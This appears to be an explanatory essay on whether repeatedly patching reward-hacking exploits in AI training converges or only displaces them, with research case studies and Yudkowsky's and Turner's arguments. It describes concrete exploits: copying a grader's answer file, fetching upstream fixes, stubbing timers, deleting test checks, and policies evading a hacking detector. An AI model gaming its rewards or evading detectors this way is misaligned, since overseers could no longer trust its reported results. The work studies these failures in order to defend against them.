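# Does patching reward exploits one after another converge, or only move the optimization elsewhere?

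## Reward exploits, patches and the ways a series of patches can end

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high training score without doing the work its designers wanted the score to measure. Designers usually patch the exploit by changing the scoring or the training environment so that the exploit no longer raises the score, and then continue training. Often the system then finds another exploit. It is disputed whether a long series of patches can produce a score that is safe to optimize or only moves the system from one flaw to the next.

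### How a policy learns from a score

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a numerical reward. The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule for choosing outputs or actions, and whatever produces its score is the *reward source*. In a variant common for language models, the policy attempts the same task several times, the reward source scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes attempts that beat the group's average more probable and the others less probable. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes batches of 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts in total. The designers' intentions affect this process only through the scores, so the algorithm also reinforces attempts that score well for a bad reason.

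Designers can rarely score the thing they want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behavior, gives the example of NetHack. A player wins this game by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but learning agents win so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for winning alone. Researchers therefore commonly train on the in-game score, which also counts killed monsters and collected gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. The in-game score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants.

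Every reward source in current use is a proxy in this sense, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. When human raters supply the judgments, training usually uses a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers raters would prefer. The reward model reduces many considerations to one number and picks up the raters' habits, such as a liking for an authoritative tone. An AI judge has its own blind spots. A program such as a test suite checks only a narrow result and not how the policy reached it, although it looks more reliable.

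Let r\*(x, y) be the value the designer would place on output y for task x, and r̃(x, y) the score the reward source gives it. Wang and colleagues call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy which overstates every output by the same constant still ranks them all correctly. The harm comes from errors that rank a bad output above a good one, and it can appear after optimization has first improved the results. Wahi computes a case with five possible outputs, where the two rarest are poor but have the highest scores. As optimization gets stronger, the average true value first rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, because most of the high-scoring outputs are good, then falls to 0.40 as the rare, overrated outputs come to dominate.

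An *exploit* is a way of scoring well on the reward source without doing what the designer intended. In an example from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a task gave an agent a 50-megabyte service log and asked for the identifiers of certain requests, which takes about eight steps of filtering without a shortcut. In one run, OpenAI's model o3 listed the task folder, found the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied them out in two steps. The answers were correct, so the score alone could not have revealed the shortcut.

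Distinguishing an exploit from honest work therefore requires a standard other than the score. For software repair, where tests supply the reward, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) counts a code change as an exploit if it passes the tests but behaves differently from a reference fix. One such change adjusted security settings only for the exact file names used in the test. The comparison also showed that three of the 14 tasks that at first seemed open to exploits had accepted only the correct fix.

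### What a patch can change

The most direct patch removes the opportunity to exploit. In Thaman's log task, the agent solved the task honestly once it could no longer reach the grader's folder. Xiaomi's engineers found agents downloading newer releases of the software they were supposed to repair and copying the published fix. The engineers cut network access, deleted the later version history, and cleared build logs and caches that could reveal the solution. Removing opportunities need not make honest work harder. Across 13 models, Thaman's hardened environments, which combined reduced file access with stricter checks, cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% against 82.8%).

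A designer can also leave the exploit possible and add a criterion to the reward. For some coding tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* multiplies the pass-or-fail test result by a score for the quality of the solution and a score for how the agent reached it, so a shoddy pass earns less than a good one. New criteria can lower the score of honest work along with that of the exploit. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result also rejected the reference fix. The worked example below shows how much penalizing honest work can matter.

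Penalties target the behavior itself, but they apply only when a detector catches it. For example, Xiaomi's training system resets an attempt's reward to zero when a grading model confirms that the agent relied on a leaked answer.

Finally, the designer can replace the grader. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports one attempt. The researchers trained a new reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one good and one showing a known exploit. The new model was about as accurate on test data as the old one. A policy trained against the new model hacked it again, mostly through different exploits.

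Real repairs do not always fit one of these categories. Dharna and colleagues recount how hide-and-seek agents on an endless playing field learned to grab a wall and run behind it forever. The researchers fenced the field and added a penalty for leaving it. In another case, a robot claw learned to hover between the camera and an object so that human raters believed it was grasping the object. The fix was to add visual depth cues, which changed what the raters could see without changing the raters or their instructions.

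Patches also differ in depth. A *surface patch* blocks the observed form of an exploit, and a *mechanism patch* removes the flaw that made it possible. If an agent fetched a solution from the web, blocking that one address is a surface patch, while cutting the network closes the whole route. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) show in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* that an exploit's underlying scheme can survive surface patches. They trained policies in simulated regulatory systems and, after each round, wrote every successful loophole into the rules as a new prohibition. In the drug patent and credit card environments, later strategies used the same underlying scheme, adapted to the wording of the prohibitions, many of which addressed a visible scoring term rather than the scheme itself.

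### Where a series of patches can end

Four measurements help tell the possible endings apart. A *retest* runs an old exploit against the patched reward source. A *re-attack* is a new search for any exploit, and the re-attack rate is the share of tasks or attempts on which that search succeeds. The *lead* is the score of the best known exploit minus the score of honest work. The fourth measurement is a running count of distinct exploits.

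*Exhaustion* means that no exploit remains for the policy to find. Xiaomi's team tried to reach it before training began. They had a dedicated agent search their coding environments for exploits, then fixed what it found. Each round exposed further weaknesses, and they repeated the process until the agent could not find a working exploit in any environment. The team warns that the policy may still find shortcuts that the screening missed. They kept auditing throughout training, and the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2%.

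The warning is sound, because whether a repeat attack finds exploits depends on the attacker as much as on the environment. Rajan gave two models the same attack prompt on the same 49 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4% of them and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 57.8%. The result also depends on how long the search runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired rewards by training new policies on them from scratch. The new policies were near-optimal in all three simulated environments, but in one, a glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

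A series of patches can also end well with exploits still open, provided they all score lower than honest work. A re-attack will succeed, since an attacker looks for anything that scores without the intended work, but training still favors honest work.

*Displacement* is the outcome in which a patch moves the policy to another exploit that earns about as much reward. The retest is clean, the re-attack succeeds, and the lead hardly changes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) produced displacement in a controlled experiment. The policy had three families of exploit available for passing coding tests, and the experimenters blocked two at a time without telling the model. In each case, the family left open made up 85–91% of all hacks. Because the experimenters left that family open on purpose, the result shows that a policy moves to another exploit when one is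 available, but not whether one always is. The argument from the "nearest unblocked strategy", the permitted strategy most like the forbidden one, addresses that second question.

In *cycling*, a patch reopens an old exploit. A grader that learns from the latest batch of exploits may stop detecting earlier ones, and the policy can return to them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a system that stores the policy's past outputs and trains its detector on them along with new ones, to prevent both forgetting and oscillation. This safeguard is evidence that the designers took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often cycling happens. A retest catches cycling only if it covers all the old exploits. Counting distinct exploits also helps tell cycling from displacement, because the total grows under displacement but stays level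 under cycling, even as attacks keep succeeding.

The hardest ending to recognize is *apparent success*, in which the measured rate of exploits falls but the true rate does not. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the experimenters penalized every hack their detector could identify, and the policies settled into a high rate of hacks it could not identify. Checks on the patches can fail the same way. In one of Rajan's repair runs, an AI judge reported that new tests had repaired seven of eight exploitable tasks, but running those tests against the exploits confirmed only one repair. A measurement cannot reveal this outcome if it relies on the detector or judge that the policy has already evaded.

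| End of the series | Retest of old exploits | Re-attack | Lead | Distinct exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | All fail | Finds nothing | No exploit to compare | Stops growing |
| Exploits remain, honest work pays best | Patched ones fail | Finds some | Negative | May keep growing |
| Displacement | Patched ones fail | Succeeds | Positive, little changed | Grows |
| Cycling | An older one works again | Succeeds | Positive | Roughly level |
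| Apparent success | Seem to fail | Seems to find little | Seems negative until an independent check | Too low |

The count of distinct exploits is the easiest of these to misread. When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of their environments, new loopholes kept accumulating to the end, while the best scores levelled off early in most of those environments. A growing count shows that the search is still finding exploits, but not that the newest ones earn more reward than honest work, or even as much as the old ones.

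### Four exploits and honest work

An invented example shows how the endings differ. Suppose honest work on a set of tasks earns an average reward of 0.60, because the policy solves some tasks and fails others. Four exploits, A to D, earn 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55. Each patch closes one exploit completely and changes nothing else, and the policy always finds the strategy with the highest reward.

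| Stage | Exploits open | Best exploit | Honest work | Lead | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any patch | 4 | 0.98 | 0.60 | +0.38 | Exploit A |
| A closed | 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 | +0.35 | Exploit B |
| B closed | 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 | Exploit C |
| C closed | 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | Honest work |

After two patches, the series looks like a clear case of displacement. Half the exploits are gone, but the policy still hacks every time and earns nearly the same reward as before. After the third patch, it stops hacking. The hacking rate alone would show no progress and then complete success, but hacking's reward lead over honest behavior was shrinking from the start, slowly at first. Behavior has converged before the exploits were exhausted, since exploit D is still there.

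If the same policy then faces harder tasks, on which honest work earns 0.20 and exploit D still earns 0.55, the exploit's lead over honest work rises from −0.05 to +0.35 and the policy takes the exploit. This happens even though every patch is still in place and no new exploit has appeared. If a share h of the tasks is hard and the policy has to use one strategy for all of them, honest work earns 0.60 − 0.40h on average, which is less than 0.55 once h passes one eighth. A policy that can tell the tasks apart will work honestly on the easy ones and exploit the hard ones, so its hacking rate will be zero in a test that uses only easy tasks.

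The size of honest work's narrow lead matters in other ways too. If the third patch had been a clumsy test that also rejected correct solutions, and had lowered the reward for honest work by 0.10 to 0.50, exploit D would win on the easy tasks as well. Training also does not normally select only the best option. In the idealized form that Wahi uses, it multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(λr̃), where λ is the strength of optimization. Suppose λ = 20, the top of the range in Wahi's illustration, and honest work and exploit D start out equally likely. If the exploit's reward is 0.05 lower than honest work's, the exploit still makes up about 27% of attempts. If its reward is 0.30 lower, it makes up about 0.25%.

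Thaman's benchmark comes close to a real version of the harder tasks. Each step has a standard and a hard variant with the same exploits available, but an honest solution takes a median of 23 tool calls on the hard variant, against 12 on the standard one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard variants but used them on 1.8% and 1.2% of the hard ones. Neither increase is large enough to be significant on its own, but none of the 13 models used exploits less often on the hard variants, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in three puzzle games, raised the difficulty in five steps, and found the same pattern for most models and games. Both studies tested finished models without training them further, so they show how a model's choice between exploits and honest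 work varies with the task, not how training would change it.

Harder tasks can also reduce reward hacking if they make the exploit harder too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found less reward hacking on a set of harder programming problems than on an easier set, and attributes this to the hacks being harder to carry out. The exploit's lead over honest work determines which one training favors, and a harder task can change the reward for either. In the example, if exploit D earned only 0.15 on the hard tasks, honest work would still earn more, at 0.20.

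A falling hacking rate across successive models is ambiguous for the same reason. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found that models which solve more problems generally hack less, but could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks. Better honest performance does remove the incentive to use an exploit, even without a patch. Once the policy earns more than 0.55 honestly on the hard tasks, exploit D no longer gives it a higher reward there either. Until then, training on those tasks rewards the exploit more than the honest attempts the policy would have to learn from.

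## The argument that each patch moves the policy to the nearest unblocked strategy

The four exploits in that example were unrelated, so closing one didn't affect which came next. In practice, exploits are often related, like the many websites from which an agent can copy a published fix. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, based a general argument against patching on this fact in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Suppose a system's decision rule selects some strategy X, and the designer adds a penalty meant to cover everything like X. The rule may then select X′, the strategy most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty.

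### An AI with the goal of human happiness

Yudkowsky's example begins with an AI whose goal is human happiness, measured by the state of people's brains. He assumes that the programmers can see what the AI plans before it acts and that it lets them edit its goal, though real programmers might not have these advantages. At first the AI organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers improve it and give it more computing power. It can now consider a wider range of actions, including giving people heroin, and it starts to plan how to do so. The programmers notice in time and add a large penalty for any event in which the AI administers heroin. The AI then makes a new plan, the programmers add another fix, and the cycle repeats.

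| What the programmers penalize | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
| The AI giving people any drug on the current list of prohibited drugs | Developing a new happiness drug that is not on the list |
| The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug | Building a separate machine to administer heroin |
| Any machine forcibly giving people heroin | Paying humans to administer it |
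| Anyone giving people happiness drugs against their will, with room left for psychiatric hospitals | An advertising campaign to make people take heroin voluntarily |
| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Helping landladies with the garbage again |

The last penalty seems to work, but the AI keeps getting more capable until the programmers can no longer edit it if it resists. It then finds that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies.

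Each penalty in the story stops the behavior it names. In Yudkowsky's summary, the AI settles into behavior that seems acceptable after a patch, and the trouble returns when it becomes able to consider new options. He would therefore expect a clean retest followed by a period of good behavior. The programmers also broaden their prohibitions from one drug to a whole class of drugs and then to third parties. But no penalty fixes the flaw in the goal, which counts a drugged brain as a happy one. Even the very broad fixes are therefore surface patches, in the terms used earlier.

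Yudkowsky doubts that the programmers could repair the goal directly by telling the AI to make people happy, but not in some weird, low-value way. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has an extremely complicated boundary, and he thinks the same is true of "low-value". If the AI already had the full human concept of low value, that one instruction would work and the programmers would need no patches.

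He finds the same pattern among people who obey the letter of the law. When lawmakers ban a profitable practice, a near copy that barely complies often replaces it. Douglas Lenat's early AI program Eurisko did something similar in a naval wargame tournament. The rules required each fleet to hold back part of its tonnage as fuel tenders, and Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. From 1982 the tournament's directors made such swaps slower. By Lenat's account, the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one new trick, a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile. Sinking a ship looks nothing like swapping it, but both remove a damaged ship from the line. The "nearest" strategy in such cases is the one with the most similar effect, and a designer who looks for variations on the old form may not think of it.

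### The premises

Applied to a policy in training, the argument runs as follows.

1. Training selects the policy for its score.
2. The forbidden strategy scored well because of features that similar strategies share.
3. The patch covers only the strategies that the designer foresaw.
4. The best-scoring strategy still open is therefore a close neighbor of the forbidden one, and possibly just as bad.

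Yudkowsky limits the argument to rich domains in which the designer lacks an exact test of success. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, so a designer who bans the center square can check every other square and confirm that none plays the same role. Nobody can check all the chemicals and tricks that do roughly what heroin does. Chess is too rich for people to list all the good moves, but a program can recognize checkmate exactly, so its designers do not have to keep patching a definition of winning. A formal proof checker comes close to such a test if it has the right statement to check, but a handful of unit tests does not.

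The step from the third premise to the conclusion needs two more assumptions: scores change gradually between similar strategies, and no honest strategy scores higher than the neighbor. A little algebra shows how they interact. Suppose that changing a strategy by one unit, on some measure of difference, never lowers its score by more than L. If the forbidden exploit scored s, an exploit at distance d from it scores at least s − Ld. When honest work scores h, that neighbor still beats honest work if

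d < (s − h) / L.

The numerator is the exploit's lead over honest work. In the earlier example, exploit A scored 0.98 and honest work scored 0.60. If L is 0.10, every exploit within three units of A scores at least 0.68, so a patch that leaves any of them open will not make honest work the best choice. If the lead is larger or the score is smoother, the patch has to block exploits further from A. With pass-or-fail tests, changing one character can take an exploit from full marks to zero, so the formula guarantees almost nothing about nearby exploits, although any that pass still earn full marks.

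Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented beneath the article that he largely agreed but saw it as an argument against one kind of design. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximize some quantity and rule out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because that approach "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was over whether advanced AI would maximize anything over a rich set of options. He expected it would, and he thought Christiano was counting on agents guided by an overseer's approval to be an exception.

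Developers have since come closer to the doomed design than Christiano's comment suggests. Xiaomi, for instance, gives zero reward for leaked answers, which is an ad hoc penalty on a score that training pushes upward. But the penalty acts on the training process, and the policy that training produces need not be a maximizer itself.

### Whether a trained policy pursues its reward

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made the best-known objection to the first premise in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and does not enter the policy as a goal. For example, a person might train a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans at those moments, so training strengthens its tendency to recognize trash and pick it up. If the robot later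 learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button. Turner added that selecting for something does not by itself produce a system that pursues it, since evolution selected humans for genetic fitness but few people make that their main goal.

On this view, a policy doesn't necessarily search all possible strategies for the one with the highest reward, as the AI in the happiness story does. It may never learn to use a high-reward exploit because it never tries it. If a patch removes the reward for a habit, the habit might simply fade.

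*2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2025) separates two behaviors that are usually both called reward hacking. Reward optimization means raising the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. Specification gaming means finding an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the answers to unit tests. Turner's 2022 claim was only about reward optimization. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led the company's model Claude toward editing its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He agrees that specification gaming is common, and most of the exploits that designers patch are of that kind. His objection therefore applies only to the idea that the policy deliberately seeks reward. Training still reinforces an exploit that the policy finds by chance, which is all the first premise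 requires.

Selection may also produce deliberate reward-seeking. Wherever the reward differs from the task, a policy that chooses actions because it expects them to score well will outscore one that merely tries to do the task. If the reward matched the task perfectly, training would favor neither policy, and Turner would be right that some further reason is needed to expect a reward-seeking one. An open exploit provides that reason, because reward-seeking scores higher there. Closing exploits therefore also weakens the pressure toward reward-seeking, while exploits that the designers overlook sustain it.

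The pseudonymous writer Gwern replies differently in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a forum discussion of Turner's essay. He imagines two networks that learn, by the same simple algorithm, to choose between a left and a right lever, only one of which gives a reward. The first network receives no input and learns to pull the left lever. If someone swaps the levers, it keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly reverses what it learned. The second network receives the history of its rewards as input. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches without further training. The algorithm does no planning in either case, but the second network has learned a procedure that tracks reward.

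A patch resembles the swap. After a patch, a policy of the first kind needs more training to find a new exploit, but a policy of the second kind can switch exploits within a single attempt if it can detect that the old one has failed.

Language models may be closer to the second kind than Turner first assumed. He now says he overlooked how much they learn about reward from their training text before reinforcement learning begins, which means that they already have thoughts about reward for it to reinforce. He considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not spontaneously produce a model that tampers with its reward signal and, when it must choose between reward and completing the task, chooses reward more than 70% of the time. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI,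 uses the term reward-seeker for a model that directly targets its grader's judgments. It cites several frontier models whose training checkpoints reasoned about what would satisfy the grader without special prompting. Turner warns that such reasoning is ambiguous, because "to get higher reward" can be loose wording for "to do well".

Whether a policy seeks reward itself or only behaves as if it does matters less for patching than for other safety questions. A commenter on Turner's later essay pointed out that a policy which does whatever an untampered reward function would score highly behaves almost exactly like a true reward optimizer, except where it can overwrite the reward value. Olli Järviniemi, who had praised the original essay in a review, later clarified that he considers various forms of reward-seeking behavior very likely and compatible with Turner's point. Redwood Research's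 *Fitness-Seekers* offers a more useful distinction for predicting what follows a patch. It separates models that pursue reward or selection from those with rote habits, such as hardcoding the answer to a faulty test case. Once the designer repairs the faulty tests, nothing triggers the habit, but a model that pursues reward still has a motive to look for the next flaw.

### When honest work is the next-best strategy

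Even the AI in the happiness story goes back to taking out the garbage for a while, because it can't yet think of a better strategy that hasn't been blocked. These periods are short in the story because the AI's goal is to produce happiness. Heroin produces far more happiness than taking out someone's garbage, so a drug that the programmers have not yet banned still beats honest work by a wide margin.

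Many training rewards have a ceiling that honest work can reach. For example, a correct program passes every test, so no exploit can score higher. On tasks that the policy can already solve, exploits therefore earn no more reward than honest work, which can compete even if a patch leaves some nearby exploits unblocked. The argument still holds for open-ended scores, such as a rater's enthusiasm or points in a game, and for tasks that the policy usually fails. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, saw exploits take hold only on math problems that the starting policy rarely solved.

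Honest work also becomes the highest-scoring strategy if the designer eventually closes every exploit that beats it, which is possible if there are finitely many such exploits. Yudkowsky's second condition, that the domain is too rich for anyone to check, is a reason to doubt that the designer would know when this had happened.

### Whether a patch can cover more than it names

The third premise treats a patch as a fixed prohibition. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed having the system learn from a series of patches instead. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes its work and knocks over a white vase, so the designer forbids it to break white vases. On later runs it breaks a blue vase and then a red one, and the list of prohibitions grows. Armstrong would give the robot the list and have it infer that the designer wants no vases broken. Even the first patch requires some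 inference, because the robot has to recognize white vases in any room and any light. He also hoped that a system given enough varied patches could infer prohibitions nobody had written down, such as one against imprisoning small children.

Armstrong left two problems open. The first is whether any realistic set of patches is deep enough for most other patches to follow from it. Yudkowsky's article gives a reason to doubt this, because if human values have many dimensions, a set of labeled examples is unlikely to cover them all. The second is that the system might learn to manipulate the person who writes the patches. A preference for simple rules helps with the first problem but can worsen the second. "Do not break vases" is simpler than a rule about white, blue and red ones. But if a person gives rewards by pressing a button, "reward comes from button presses" is simpler than any account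 of what the person wants.

Unlike Armstrong's robot, language models have already learned concepts such as cheating from human text, so a few penalties might be enough to indicate which concept is being penalized. *Countdown-Code* offers some support for this. It describes training models on an arithmetic puzzle in which they must combine given numbers to reach a target and return both a solution and the code that tests it. The paper reports that as the penalty for hacking in the puzzle increased, one model's hacking rate also fell on two other sets of programming problems, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other.

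A patch's effect on other exploits seems to depend on how similarly the model represents them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* tested detectors on kinds of exploit they had not been trained on. Detectors carried over fairly well between flattery and padding answers with extra length, scoring 0.75–0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.55–0.62 when one of the two exploits was gaming code tests. Mitigation followed the same pattern. Training a policy only to game code tests also raised its rate of flattery from 36.2% to 58.7%. A patch for one exploit can therefore reduce others that resemble it, but a missed exploit can encourage others.

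A less favorable result comes from the same arithmetic puzzle. The penalties in *Countdown-Code* relied on knowing whether the model had really hacked, but *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* used a detector that could detect only one of three defined exploits, in which the model replaces the test with one that always passes. Under a penalty, the policy stopped using this exploit completely. On about 26% of attempts, it instead deleted the part of the test that checks whether the solution uses each number only once. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The new exploit is close to the old one, since both tamper with the test that the model hands back. Before reinforcement learning began, it was also the more common of the two exploits the detector missed, at 1.6% of attempts against 0.8%.

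One of the smaller environments in that study illustrates the argument with single words. The reward source gave a small bonus for using the intensifiers "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed" in answers to questions about color, and the detector recognized all of them except "indeed". With a penalty in place, the policy consistently used "indeed" in its answers.

These findings are compatible with those from *Countdown-Code*. Even if the model might have learned a general rule from the penalties, training rewards it for learning an exception wherever the detector has a gap. The same study also tried a method that left the reward unchanged and confined what the model learned from flagged attempts to a part of the network that the experimenters later removed. This suppressed the unflagged exploits too. The model could apparently treat flagged and unflagged exploits as the same kind of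 behavior when the reward gave it no incentive to evade the detector.

Armstrong's proposal faces the same difficulty if training continues after the robot has inferred the rule. A robot that has concluded from two patches that it should not break vases will still earn more reward by rushing past a red one, and training will reinforce that behavior. To prevent this, the inferred rule would have to change the reward, not only the robot's belief about what the designer wants.

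Yudkowsky recommends that designers list the strategies an AI may use and exclude everything else, which avoids the need to infer a boundary from prohibitions. An agent that can reach only a few named servers operates under a small version of this rule. Such a list is much easier to write for tools and addresses than for ways of making people happy.

### What follows a patch under a stronger or weaker optimizer

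The argument supports a claim about a very capable optimizer, which compares all available strategies and selects the best. It also supports a weaker claim about current training runs, which reinforce whichever attempts happen to score well, and the two claims lead to different expectations.

| | Very capable optimizer | Present training run |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the patch | It takes the best strategy still open, even one it has never tried | The old exploit stops paying, and a new one spreads only as training reinforces it |
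| Which exploit comes next | The highest-scoring one, however different it looks | One that the policy already produces now and then and the reward source accepts |
| When honest work lasts | While every open exploit scores lower | Also while higher-scoring exploits go untried |
| What greater capability does | It opens new options that no patch covers | It brings more exploits within reach, and also more honest successes |

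"Nearest" fits the weaker claim better than the stronger one. A perfect optimizer picks the highest-scoring strategy still available, which will resemble the old one only to the extent that similar strategies have similar scores. In the happiness story, the last plan, rewiring people's brains, is very different from an advertising campaign. Training also tends to keep the next strategy close to the last, because new attempts come from the current policy and mostly resemble what it already does. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit by rule, they could name the next one in three of four runs from how often the policy produced each exploit and how often the judge accepted it.

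Training can miss a rare exploit that a very capable optimizer would use at once if it earned the most reward. With batches the size of Xiaomi's, about 25,000 attempts, an exploit that the policy tries once in a million attempts would turn up about once in 40 batches, and one that it tries once in a billion would probably never appear in an ordinary run. So if no exploit appears after a run's third patch, that is good evidence about that policy and the search it carried out, but much weaker evidence that the patched reward would be safe with a stronger policy. When a patch does shift one of today's models to another exploit, that doesn't show that the model plans for reward, because reinforcement of a nearby exploit is enough to cause the shift without any planning.

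A language model that reasons about its grader falls between the two columns. It can work out from a description of the tests that an exploit should pass, then try it deliberately, so it may regularly think of an exploit that random variation would produce once in a billion attempts.

### Correction without understanding

Jeremy Gillen raises a related worry in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025). He questions the hope that engineers can start with a roughly corrigible AI, one that is mostly willing to let people correct it, and fix its faults as they appear. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builders can fix the leaks and drag that lake tests expose. The hard part is to work out how the ocean differs from the lake and strengthen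 the ship accordingly, and they have no hope of doing that by making blind changes until each visible problem goes away.

In machine learning, the quickest way to remove a bad behavior is to collect examples of it and train against them. The behavior disappears, but the engineers do not know whether they removed its cause or taught the model to pass their tests. If they taught it to pass the tests, they have also lost the evidence that anything was wrong. Gillen expects this process to fix the detectable problems quickly and then stall, leaving the most serious ones in place.

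Gillen himself gives the best general reply, which is that nobody expects certainty from testing, but engineers can improve every part of the process. They can learn to read a model's internal workings to catch problems that do not show in its behavior, and they can get better at predicting how a change in training will generalize. Each problem they find and fix then improves the odds. Gillen accepts this but thinks the gains level off soon after the visible problems run out.

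One commenter answered that safety engineers routinely deal with this by moving beyond their test conditions a little at a time. They would take the ship to sea for half an hour on a calm day, study the sensor readings, and go further next time. Gillen replied that extrapolating from safe tests to unsafe conditions takes theory that the field does not have. Another commenter suggested that an AI that notices its behavior drifting could report it before the drift became serious. Gillen conceded that such a middle stage can exist, but he expects most changes of this kind to happen too fast to catch. His article adds that an AI capable of doing research may pass a test because it recognizes that it is being tested.

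The case for small steps is stronger for flaws in a reward source than for corrigibility, because the designer can often inspect the flaw directly. For example, an engineer who has cut an agent's network access can confirm that downloads fail without knowing the agent's motives. Gillen's worry applies most clearly to penalties that depend on a detector. For those penalties, small steps help only if the developer also checks each one with a test that was not used in the penalty.

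## The argument that exploits are finite and can be used up

An engineer who cuts an agent's network access stops every exploit that depends on a download. If an environment has a finite number of exploitable flaws, engineers who keep fixing them should eventually fix them all. This is the main argument for expecting patching to converge.

1. A training environment is a finite artifact: some files, a grader and a fixed set of actions open to the policy.
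2. It therefore contains a finite number of flaws.
3. Each sound patch removes at least one flaw and adds none.
4. Patching therefore ends, after at most as many patches as there were flaws at the start.

In 2026 Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation asked alignment researchers how much a new Anthropic report supported the plan to "just fix the RL envs" (reinforcement learning environments). He called this plan a large part of his remaining hope for aligning AI by ordinary engineering. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic has some alignment problems* (2026) and replies that nobody can fully carry out the plan, but that putting much more effort into fixing environments would be worthwhile.

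*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into an automatic procedure. One language model attacks a task's grader, a second patches whatever worked, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that the patched grader still accepts real solutions. After three failed attacks in a row, the loop stops and labels the task robust "against the current hacker". The loop in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) also stops when attacks fail or its budget runs out. Neither stopping rule proves that no flaws remain. When Zhong and colleagues attacked their patched graders with stronger models, 0% of attacks succeeded on one benchmark, but 17% still succeeded on another.

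### Flaws and exploits

The second step concerns flaws, and a single flaw can support any number of exploits. In KernelBench, the benchmark on which attacks fell to 0%, an agent must write correct, fast code for graphics processors. The original grader timed the code with an ordinary Python function, which the agent's code could replace with one that always returned zero. There are endless ways to write such a replacement, but they all rely on the same flaw, so moving the timer into a process that the agent cannot modify defeats them all.

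The number of exploits can therefore keep growing while the number of flaws stays fixed. The surface patches in the experiment by Liu and colleagues often removed no flaw, so the experiment is evidence against the third step, not the second.

A single task can also have several flaws. One task in the audit by Zhong and colleagues asked agents to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, some started a dummy process that looked like a display server, and some replaced the command that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected lines. Checking that the command is genuine would not block the other two exploits.

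Across tasks, the designer is in a better position, because one patch can remove far more than the single flaw that the third step requires. The audit found exploits in 323 of 1,968 tasks, but the same patterns recurred, such as reading answers from unguarded files. The 100 KernelBench tasks in the study all use one grader, so repairing its timer protects all of them.

It is harder to say where the artifact ends. In another KernelBench exploit, the model used Python's memory tools to find and slow down the reference program that the grader timed its code against. The model's own code then appeared to run 93,862 times faster. The flaw was that the grader, the Python runtime and the submitted code shared one process, which someone reading the grader's rules could easily miss. The finite artifact therefore includes all the software the model can reach, and each added tool enlarges it.

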